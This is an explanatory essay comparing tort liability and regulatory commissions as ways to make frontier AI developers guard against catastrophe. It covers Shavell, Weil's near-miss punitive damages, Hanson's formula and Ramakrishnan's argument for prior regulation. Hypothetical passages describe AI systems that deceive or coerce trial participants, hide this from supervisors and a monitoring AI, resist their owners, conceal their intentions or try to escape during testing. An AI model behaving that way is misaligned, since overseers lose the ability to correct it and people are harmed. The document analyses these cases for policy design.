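# Liability or a regulatory commission: two ways to make AI developers guard against catastrophe

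## What liability and regulation each do, and when each fails

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers and some of these developers think such a model could one day cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments have long had two ways to make companies guard against harming others. One is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which victims enforce by suing afterward. The other is a regulator, a public agency or commission that can set safety rules, inspect companies, license them, fine them or halt their activities.

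Most dangerous industries are subject to both liability and regulation. The argument over AI is about which to rely on more. That depends on whether firms respond more reliably to their own financial exposure than to supervision, and whether officials have the knowledge and motive to do better. Economists and lawyers worked out much of the general theory decades ago, with polluted streams, explosives and trucks in mind.

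### How a lawsuit for harm works

Tort law determines when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. To win an ordinary case, the victim must prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that a court can value the harm in money (the damages).

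Many lawsuits fail because the plaintiff cannot prove causation. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the economics of liability, gives the example of a surgeon who operates carelessly but owes nothing because the patient would have died anyway. Where the cause is uncertain, courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the loss, so a factory that is 40% likely to have caused each cancer in a town may pay for none of them. Negligence law also penalizes only the failure to prevent dangers that someone could reasonably have foreseen, according to Polisar's *From Individual to System Blame*. This makes it less effective at preventing the first accident of a kind than later ones.

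A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. Shavell is generally wary of these, because a firm that expects to pay more than the harm it does may spend too much on caution. But he supports them where wrongdoers often escape liability. If a firm that dumps waste at night is caught one time in four, total damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal the harm, which restores its incentive to take the right amount of care.

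Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, the usual rule, a defendant pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In theory, strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm bears exactly that sum, so it chooses the same x to minimize its own costs. Under negligence, a court sets the required care at that level, and the firm meets it because it would risk paying for the whole harm if it spent less and would gain nothing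 by spending more.

Negligence and strict liability differ in what courts must know and in how they affect the amount of dangerous activity. Under negligence, a court has to work out what precautions cost and how much they reduce the risk, while under strict liability it only has to determine who caused the harm and how large it was. Negligence also gives a firm no reason to take a precaution that a court could never observe. And because a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, it has too little reason to cut back on a dangerous activity. Under negligence, an AI developer that had run every test a court would recognize would owe nothing for any harm its models still caused, and training fewer or less dangerous models would not reduce its liability.

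### What a commission can do that a court cannot

Courts mostly act after the harm. Judges can order someone to stop a risky activity, but they rarely do. *Safety and Health Regulation* recounts a case in which a railroad objected to the removal of pillars in a mine because the ground might sink under a train. The court sided with the railroad because money paid afterwards would not make up for lost lives. Far more often, the law tries to prevent accidents through agency rules.

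Prior regulation, which lawyers call "ex ante", consists of rules and checks that apply before any harm has occurred. A commission can forbid a company to operate until it has shown that its plant is safe. It can send inspectors when nobody has complained, and it can bind every firm in an industry at once, whereas a court judgment binds only the parties to one case. It can also keep specialists on the same subject for years. American courts have tried to do some of this work in cases about toxic substances, product defects and medical malpractice, but *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), concludes that courts are "not very good at acting like agencies".

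### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) proposed four tests for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on regulation. People on both sides of the AI debate still use these tests in their arguments.

Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm understands the risks better than regulators do. No official knows, for example, the odds that a particular backyard tree will fall on the neighbor's garage. Officials may know more when recognizing the danger takes medical or ecological expertise. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI regulators would know less about the risks than developers do.

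Liability does not fully deter a firm that could cause more damage than its assets would cover, because the firm could not pay the full award. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. Economists have measured this effect among oil and gas producers.

Liability can fail because no one sues. Victims may not know what made them ill, the illness may take decades to appear, or the harm may be spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

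Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time use up a dollar or more for every dollar a lawsuit delivers to a victim. But those costs arise only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to be staffed every year. That favors liability for very unlikely events, as *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* also points out. A catastrophe is very unlikely but also too large for the developer to pay for, which favors regulation even though liability would cost less to run.

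### A firm that cannot pay for the worst case

A developer's expected liability can be far smaller than the harm it risks causing if it can't pay for all the damage. For example, if a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm (probability multiplied by loss) is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected liability is a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million.

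Suppose that a precaution costing $200 million would halve the risk. It would be worth $500 million to society, for a net gain of $300 million. But it would save the firm only $25 million, half of its expected liability, so the firm would lose $175 million by taking it. A firm that considered only its liability would not take the precaution.

Those figures assume strict liability and that an accident would certainly lead to a lawsuit. A negligence rule gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive. If a court would count the precaution as part of reasonable care, a firm that took it would owe nothing after an accident. It would save the whole $50 million, but that is still only a quarter of the precaution's price. The firm would need assets of $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself under negligence, and $400 billion under strict liability. Larger awards would not strengthen the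 incentive, because the firm already could not pay the compensatory damages in full.

The firm also won't fix the problem by insuring itself. A company with $50 billion that buys $1 trillion of cover is mostly paying to insure a loss that would fall on other people. Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, and making a richer business partner answer for the harm. Another is a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the tax would be $1 billion, which the developer can afford, and the precaution would cut it by $500 million, so the firm would buy the precaution. But to set the tax, the government would have to know that the chance of the harm was 1 in 1,000. A regulator that ordered the precaution would need to know less, but it would still have to know that the precaution existed and roughly what it achieved.

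The calculation leaves out some incentives besides liability that might make a real firm more careful: its reputation, the threat of prison for its managers, and its owners' own exposure to the catastrophe. No one knows how strong these incentives are.

### Why both together usually beat either alone

The tests seldom all favor the same approach. Shavell (1983) built the main ones into a formal model in a working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which appeared in a journal the next year as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how that harm varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for every firm. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.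 Under liability, firms adjust their care to their own danger, but all of them take too little because they may escape a lawsuit or lack the money to pay for the harm.

Used together, liability and regulation make up for each other's weaknesses. The standard requires a minimum level of care from firms that would otherwise take too little. More dangerous firms exceed that minimum because they have more to lose in court. Since the regulator no longer relies on the standard to control those firms, it can lower the standard and stop overburdening the safer ones.

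Shavell works through an example in which firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, every amount being equally likely. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard is $86.12 of spending on care. The outcome with liability depends on how far firms' incentives fall short:

| Assets and chance of being sued | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if both are used | Firms that the standard affects |
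|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

The last row matters most for catastrophes. When firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, or will probably never be sued, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't lead any firm to take more care than the standard requires, so regulation alone works as well as the combination. The developer in the trillion-dollar example could pay for 5% of the damage. On this model, the case for using both is strongest when a firm could pay for most of the harm, and it weakens as the harm grows relative to what the firm can pay.

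In an extension of the model that bears on new technologies, the regulator knows something that firms don't about a danger common to all of them. If that danger is worse than firms suppose, liability alone leads even firms that could pay for the harm to take too little care, and the best standard rises. If the danger is milder, the best standard may be no standard at all. It therefore matters a great deal whether an AI agency would learn things that developers had missed.

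### Whether regulators want the right things

Shavell assumes a regulator that has limited information but no interests of its own, and that aims only to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions down. The economist George Stigler had already attacked this view of government. His central thesis in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists now use the term "capture" for a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees.

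A rule that favors an industry may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each consumer only a few dollars, so the firms organize and the consumers barely notice. As ProMarket (2021) summarizes the theory, the firms can lobby, pay for campaigns and reward officials with jobs after they leave office. Stigler thought the favor they most want in return is often protection from new competitors. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that the weight limits American states put on trucks in the early 1930s were stricter where railroads ran short hauls and so faced more competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train.

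If Stigler was right, a licensing commission for AI might shield the largest developers from their rivals while doing little about the danger. But his claim that regulation serves the industry "as a rule" was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of the article, and that it adopted sweeping environmental rules over industry's objections. They also find his evidence weak. States with long rail hauls may have allowed heavier trucks because they had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. And some officials take the job because they believe in it. Capture is a real risk, but it has to be shown for each agency.

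Regulators also face pressures that don't involve anyone buying influence. An agency that oversees a highly technical industry needs staff who understand it, and most of those people work in the industry or hope to. Hiring them helps the agency meet Shavell's test of knowledge but makes the problem of motive worse. Some agencies have a legal duty to promote the industry they regulate, and every refusal to grant an approval conflicts with that duty. Nearly all agencies depend on politicians for their budgets, and a firm with allies in the legislature can get a strict regulator's budget cut.

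Fear of blame has the opposite effect, making officials more cautious. An official who approves a product that kills people can expect hearings and headlines, but one who holds back a product that would have saved as many lives can expect little criticism, since nobody can name the people who died waiting. The same agency can therefore be too soft on established firms and too slow with anything new.

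Courts and legislatures share some of these problems. Juries see the injured person but not the customers who benefited, so courts also give too much weight to visible accidents. Courts are less prone to the other problems because judges hear cases from every industry, have no duty to promote any of them, and seldom leave the bench to work for a defendant. However, many American states elect their judges, who need money to campaign.

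Legislators are more exposed to industry influence than judges, since they need campaign funds, may want jobs later, and are supposed to look after both growth and safety. Much of Stigler's argument is about legislators, and Carrigan and Coglianese criticize him for not distinguishing them from agency staff. Legislators also write liability law. They can pass a liability cap, which limits what a firm must pay for an accident, or a liability shield, which frees a firm from liability, often on condition that it follows certain rules. An industry powerful enough to capture a commission can therefore lobby the legislature to weaken liability as well.

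## Gabriel Weil's proposal: make developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law in New York, wants lawsuits to be the main way American law controls the dangers of AI, with regulators filling the gaps. His proposal addresses catastrophes for which no court could collect damages, because they would bankrupt the developer or bring down the legal system. Weil would have courts collect the money earlier, when an AI system has done less harm but could easily have done much more. He calls such an incident a near miss.

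Weil set out the idea in a law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He defended it that August in an essay, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung in Lawfare, who gave lawsuits a smaller role and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil's proposal combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses. He was still presenting this combination in a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

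### Why Weil prefers lawsuits to rules

A developer collects the profits from a powerful model, while much of the risk falls on people who have no dealings with the company. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected profit is $50 billion. But American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, which makes the bet a net loss for the world.

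Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, but he doesn't think a tax on expected harm would work as well for AI. A tax suits carbon because every ton does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so a fair tax would be hard to set. But someone harmed by an AI system can often identify the system and sue the company behind it.

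Weil's main argument against relying on a commission is that developers understand their systems better than any agency will. A regulator has to know how large a risk is and what would reduce it. Liability leaves finding ways to reduce the risk to the companies that employ most of the experts. Weil admits that even these companies don't know how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, but he thinks this strengthens the case against rules, because officials can't require the right steps if nobody knows what they are. A developer that expected to pay for the risk might decide to wait six months for better tools for examining how its model works, even though no rule would have required the delay.

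This argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A developer knows its own model, but it may know little about how terrorists would use the model or what a rival found last month. An agency that collected reports from every developer could know more about both.

Weil also argues that rules are good at spreading existing precautions but bad at producing new ones. Once a company has run the tests the rules require, it has no legal reason to invent a better test. Negligence has the same weakness, because courts mostly look for well-established precautions. Under strict liability, the company gains from any new method that costs less than the damages it prevents. The company would still do too little research, since a safety method that one developer discovers also helps its rivals. Weil would use prizes and subsidies to encourage the additional research.

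Weil accepts rules that clearly do more good than harm, provided that a company that follows them can still be sued. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, saying it could leave nothing in place of the state rules.

### Strict liability for dangerous models

To win a negligence case today, a victim of an AI system would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to build a safe system. Courts also won't ask whether the company should have built the system at all. Similarly, when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth making.

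Product liability wouldn't help much, although lawyers often call it strict. A victim who blames a product's design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which raises the same difficulty. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it might not cover a developer that used a model for its own purposes.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, uncommon activities that carry strict liability because they stay dangerous even when people take care. He thinks training and deploying the most capable models could carry strict liability too, but he doesn't expect courts to treat any software this way unless someone persuades them it is that dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case, based on how quickly models are getting better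 at breaking into computer systems.

A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

Weil also wants two smaller changes. A developer might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen exactly how its system went wrong, so he would have courts ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. He would also let damages for a death include the value of the life to the person who lost it. Almost every American state lets relatives sue for their own losses, but nobody can recover that value. Under the current rule, a quick and painless human extinction would logically produce no damages, since it would leave no relatives. Weil doubts a court would go that far, but he expects the law to undervalue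 any AI disaster whose main effect is to kill people.

### Insurance that grows with a model's capabilities

Under Weil's plan, a company could train or deploy a dangerous model only if it had liability insurance or enough capital of its own to cover the harm. The required amount would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do, and the company would have to find an insurer willing to cover that harm at a price the company could afford.

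Insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. The threat of damages has little effect on an executive who thinks the harm will never happen, and Weil mentions Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who doesn't take the risk of human extinction seriously. An insurer would lose money by underestimating the danger, so it has a reason to assess it more carefully. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their costs unless someone can hold them liable.

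A regulator would find it hard to decide how much insurance to require. Weil told AXRP that the largest current policies cover around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban, because no developer could buy it, but if the regulator accepted $10 billion, the insurer would have no reason to care about damage beyond that. Weil suggests starting with a low estimate of what the market can insure and raising the requirement when a company shows that it can buy more.

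Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would make more money available to victims by having rival firms jointly cover damage that one firm could not afford. Riskier firms would pay more, with risk estimated from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. These measures have the same flaw as an AI tax, because a careful firm and a careless one might use the same amount of computing power.

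Another worry is that strict liability could raise the cost of ordinary people's insurance against injury so much that it hurts the people it should protect (Geistfeld 2026, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*).

Weil acknowledges that compulsory insurance is partly a form of prior regulation. An agency would have to judge how dangerous a model was before anyone used it, and he doubts agencies can make that kind of judgment well. But its job would be easier than writing safety rules, because it would need to estimate only the size of the danger and could leave the choice of precautions to the company and its insurer.

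### Punitive damages for harm that did not happen

Weil's most original idea concerns the damage above what anyone can insure. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. It hides this from the people in charge and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The participants become seriously ill and sue.

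Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

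Weil justifies the award by what the company could have known when it deployed the system. The company presumably thought the system was trustworthy, and was wrong. It could not have been confident that a system willing to deceive its supervisors would do so only over a drug trial, rather than wait for a chance to do something worse.

In Shavell's argument, the firm that dumps waste at night pays extra for harm it did without being caught. Weil's punitive damages extend that argument to harm that only might have happened. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability and insurance, recommends a similar package of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes.

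Weil's award would solve the problem of the judgment-proof firm under favorable conditions. Under ordinary strict liability, the $200 million precaution would reduce the expected liability of the developer with $50 billion in assets by only $25 million. If a near miss were certain to come first, the award would equal the expected harm, which is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would buy the precaution because it would save $500 million by spending $200 million.

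American courts could not make such an award under current law, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and a developer can create a serious risk without either. Weil thinks this requirement makes sense if punitive damages are meant to express disapproval, but not if they are meant to deter. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, made much the same point decades ago, but courts did not follow them. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil adds that courts could not easily drop the requirement for AI alone, so they would have to change it for everyone.

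He therefore puts more hope in legislation, which could also make the new rule known before the first case arose. But he told AXRP that when American legislators reform tort law, it is almost always to limit liability. He sees the best chance in a future moment of alarm, when politicians are already considering a ban on training larger models and would see making companies pay for the risks they create as moderate by comparison.

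### The Supreme Court's limits

Even punitive damages authorized by statute would have to meet constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million in a case where compensation was $1 million. The court said that few awards would be constitutional if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation.

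At 9 to 1, the highest whole-number single-digit ratio, the 100 participants could receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $2 billion that Weil wants the company to pay. A $2 billion award at that ratio would require the near miss to cause about $222 million in damage.

The Court has sometimes allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's dishonest scheme would have done far more damage if it had succeeded. That reasoning seems to help Weil, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of Weil's trillion dollars of harm would fall on people who had nothing to do with the drug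 trial.

Weil acknowledges the due process problem and suggests that a statute could ease it by giving companies fair warning. The statute would answer a company's complaint of surprise, but it may not let 100 people collect damages for a danger to everyone else. Weil also suggests paying some of the money into an AI safety fund. That would reduce the participants' windfall, but on its own it would not change the fact that they were being awarded damages for a danger to others. A legislature might do better to create a separate penalty payable to the state, but that would look much like a regulator's fine.

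### What happens if near misses are rare

A $2 billion award is the right size only if a near miss is certain to happen. If the chance of a near miss that reaches court is one in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm.

Weil has a general formula that can correct for this. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates one plaintiff's punitive damages, S, as:

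S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. EP measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a company prevents the plaintiff's kind of injury. For precautions that halve the injury, EP is 1 if they also halve the risk of catastrophe and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

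The size of the award depends on whether CT means the harm expected before deployment or the harm that actually occurred. Before deployment, a one-in-ten chance of $10 million of harm is an expected harm of $1 million. If CT is $1 million, and EP and EA are equal, each participant receives $200 million and the total award is $20 billion. The company has a one-in-ten chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $2 billion, which is the right amount. But Weil then says that estimating CT just requires working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That is $10 million, which brings the award back down to $2 billion and the expected payment to $200 million. His drug-trial example also uses the harm that actually occurred.

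Only the expected harm gives the right incentive. It also avoids rewarding a company that prevents embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company halves the chance of a near miss, from 10% to 5%, and does nothing else. With CT as expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion, so the expected punitive payment stays at $2 billion. With CT as actual harm, the award stays at $2 billion, so the company cuts its expected payment from $200 million to $100 million just by making a warning less likely.

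Using expected harm has two costs. The jury has to estimate how likely the near miss was, which is a good deal harder than adding up the plaintiffs' losses. The awards also become very large:

| Chance of a near miss | Expected payment if the award is always $2 billion | Award needed for an expected payment of $2 billion | What a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay under the larger award |
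|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 4% | $80 million | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $500 million |

A $20 billion award is twice the size of the largest insurance policies Weil describes, though a developer with $50 billion could pay it. If the chance of a near miss is below 4%, the necessary award would exceed that developer's $50 billion. Near-miss awards would then run into the judgment-proof problem they were supposed to avoid.

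This problem gets worse as the risk grows. On the figures above, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the developer's assets even if a near miss is certain. For a one-in-1,000 chance, the expected loss is $80 trillion, far more than any company could pay. The scheme therefore works best for unlikely catastrophes that usually follow smaller incidents. For greater risks, Weil would have to rely on the insurance requirement to prevent deployment. Insurance may not cover the punitive damages themselves, since some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against them.

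### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Weil would let each side's experts argue about the risk in court, as in other technical cases. He suggests that they use tests of the model to study particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10% and 2%, the chance of disaster by that route would be 0.2%, the figure in the drug-trial example. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum estimate of the total, because the experts might have missed some routes.

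Weil argues that juries have an advantage over regulators because they decide after a system has failed and can learn about the danger from the failure. But his own rules limit how much they can use what they learn. The award is supposed to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed at deployment, so he says experts should not raise their risk estimates just because the near miss happened. The failure can still help them choose which routes to catastrophe to study, and it may lead to evidence of what the company knew or should have known.

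Some people doubt that juries can estimate the risk. Weil replies that regulators need an estimate too, because no agency can decide whether a precaution is worth its cost without some idea of the risk it reduces. He adds that regulators have the harder task, because they must also know which precautions work.

He is right that regulators can't avoid the question, but they can often manage with a less exact answer. The $200 million precaution that halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth buying if that chance is above 1 in 2,500. A regulator that thought the chance was somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 could order the precaution without narrowing the range. A jury would have to choose a number in that range, and its award could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, even if a near miss had been certain. The regulator would, however, need to know more than the jury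 about remedies.

The incentive can work even if juries make mistakes, because a company responds to the average award it expects. Weil therefore thinks that errors will do little harm as long as they are not biased in one direction. But this is true only if the company can pay even the largest awards. If it can't, the more juries disagree, the less it expects to pay. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, but half of juries would award nothing and the other half $80 billion. The average award is still correct, but a company with $50 billion would expect to pay only $25 billion.

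### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a way to avoid estimating the probability at all. "Foom" is a slang term for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that it escapes human control. In Hanson's *Foom Liability*, he reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which an AI system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails. He would apply strict liability to them, require insurance, and set the damages by a fixed formula:

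D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose in advance. N here is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent owners who failed to monitor it, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

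If M were $10 million and F were 3, the drug-trial case would start from $20 million. If a jury found that the system had acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and had deceived people, damages would be $20 million × 27, or $540 million. If the jury also found that the owners had monitored the system negligently, damages would rise to $1.62 billion.

The advantage is that the jury answers eight fairly concrete questions and never has to estimate the probability of human extinction. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that there is no reason to weight them equally, and that the result may not match the actual risk. The example supports him, since one doubtful answer triples the award. Hanson's list also focuses on AI systems that escape control, so it would miss much of the danger from people who use a model to build a weapon.

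Weil's formula is meant to calculate the right amount, but nobody yet knows how to measure the numbers it needs. Hanson's formula is easier to apply, though it may give the wrong amount. Weil told AXRP that he would welcome a simpler formula that came close to his own, and that a legislature could write one into law. A response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, keeps the insurance and proposes that the most ambitious developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's plan would amount to a near-total ban on developing human-level AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause or a ban.

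### Dangers that lawsuits would miss

Weil concedes that his plan would fail for catastrophes that come without near misses. If developers and their insurers were confident that no near miss would come, they would have little reason to fear punitive damages. An AI system that could hide its intentions until it was sure of success might never do a small harm first. Weil thinks many dangerous systems would be less patient or less capable. One might care only about its current task and not mind getting caught afterwards, and another might try to take over computers and fail. But he doesn't claim to know how common such failures would be.

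Some near misses would also never reach a court, because they injure nobody. There might be no victim to sue the developer if the police stopped a terrorist who had used a model to design a virus, or if a company caught its own model trying to escape during a test. A regulator could investigate either incident and order changes, whereas Weil's plan works only if someone who has suffered a loss sues.

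A precaution might also prevent the small harms but leave the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. A developer could train a system not to lie to patients without making it less willing to deceive its supervisors about something more important. Weil's formula allows for this by reducing the punitive damages for injuries that have little connection with the larger risk, which requires someone to measure that connection.

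Liability may also fail to reach foreign developers, because an American court can award damages against a Chinese company but may be unable to collect them. A treaty under which China and the United States enforced each other's judgments would help, though Weil doubts that it is feasible. He also accepts that a private company may be unable to protect its models from hackers working for a foreign government, however much it would owe in damages. He would consider security rules and direct government help for that problem. If the American government took over the developers, victims could sue only with its permission, and taxpayers would pay the damages.

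There are also harms for which no court would award damages. Political disinformation may affect an election without giving any one voter a claim. In Weil's other example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care, and an OpenAI system then hurts someone. The victim might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore thinks direct regulation of openly released models may be necessary.

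## Ketan Ramakrishnan's case for regulating before harm occurs

Weil expects developers to look for dangers because they will have to pay for any harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the prospect of paying can also give a developer a reason not to look. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he spends most of 90 pages defending negligence as the best rule for courts to apply to AI. But he concludes that lawsuits can't be the main protection against catastrophe, and that governments urgently need to supervise developers before harm occurs.

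Ramakrishnan's view has shifted. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) treated liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived and a useful supplement after that. That September, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. OpenAI had reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them could do so.

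### Why a developer might avoid looking for dangers

If a model hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use records of the developer's safety tests to show that the model was capable of causing the injury. They can also use them to show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Careful testing can help the company, since it is evidence of reasonable care. But a company that cared only about its legal costs might decide not to run a test, or not to follow up on a worrying result.

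Ramakrishnan notes that this problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. But the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer products also answer to agencies that can demand information about risks. American AI developers face little such pressure, so there is less to offset the fear of lawsuits. The problem also matters more for AI because most of the people able to discover its dangers work for the developers.

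Lawsuits also bring some information out. Lawyers for people injured in car accidents have helped start recalls, and families suing over chatbots have alleged that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. Developers have also published bad news about their own models, such as OpenAI's warnings about biological risks. Ramakrishnan accepts that these companies aren't purely selfish, but he sees no reason to think they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. He doesn't try to measure whether lawsuits suppress more information than they reveal.

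In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help, since a company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to fear from evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of what the model can do would become even more damaging, because a victim who proved that the model caused the harm would not also have to prove that the company was careless.

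Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may record a criminal using the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy, and the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing, the more dangerous choice, therefore makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed. Negligence law gives the developer some reason to hold back that strict liability does not, because a court might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

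The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the concealment problem worse. Juries would estimate the chance of a catastrophe partly from tests of the model, so a developer's own tests could become evidence for a multibillion-dollar award against it. Skipping the tests would not be a defense, because Weil's standard is what a reasonable developer would have believed. But the jury would have less evidence, and nobody could sue over a near miss that the company kept secret.

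### Unproven causes and late judgments

Connecting an injury with an AI developer can be hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen and who may never learn that the thief used AI. Even if the victim finds out, several other parties may have played a part, such as the thief and a company that adapted the model.

Under negligence, the victim also has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model then gave someone dangerous advice, the victim would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil considers this a reason to prefer strict liability.

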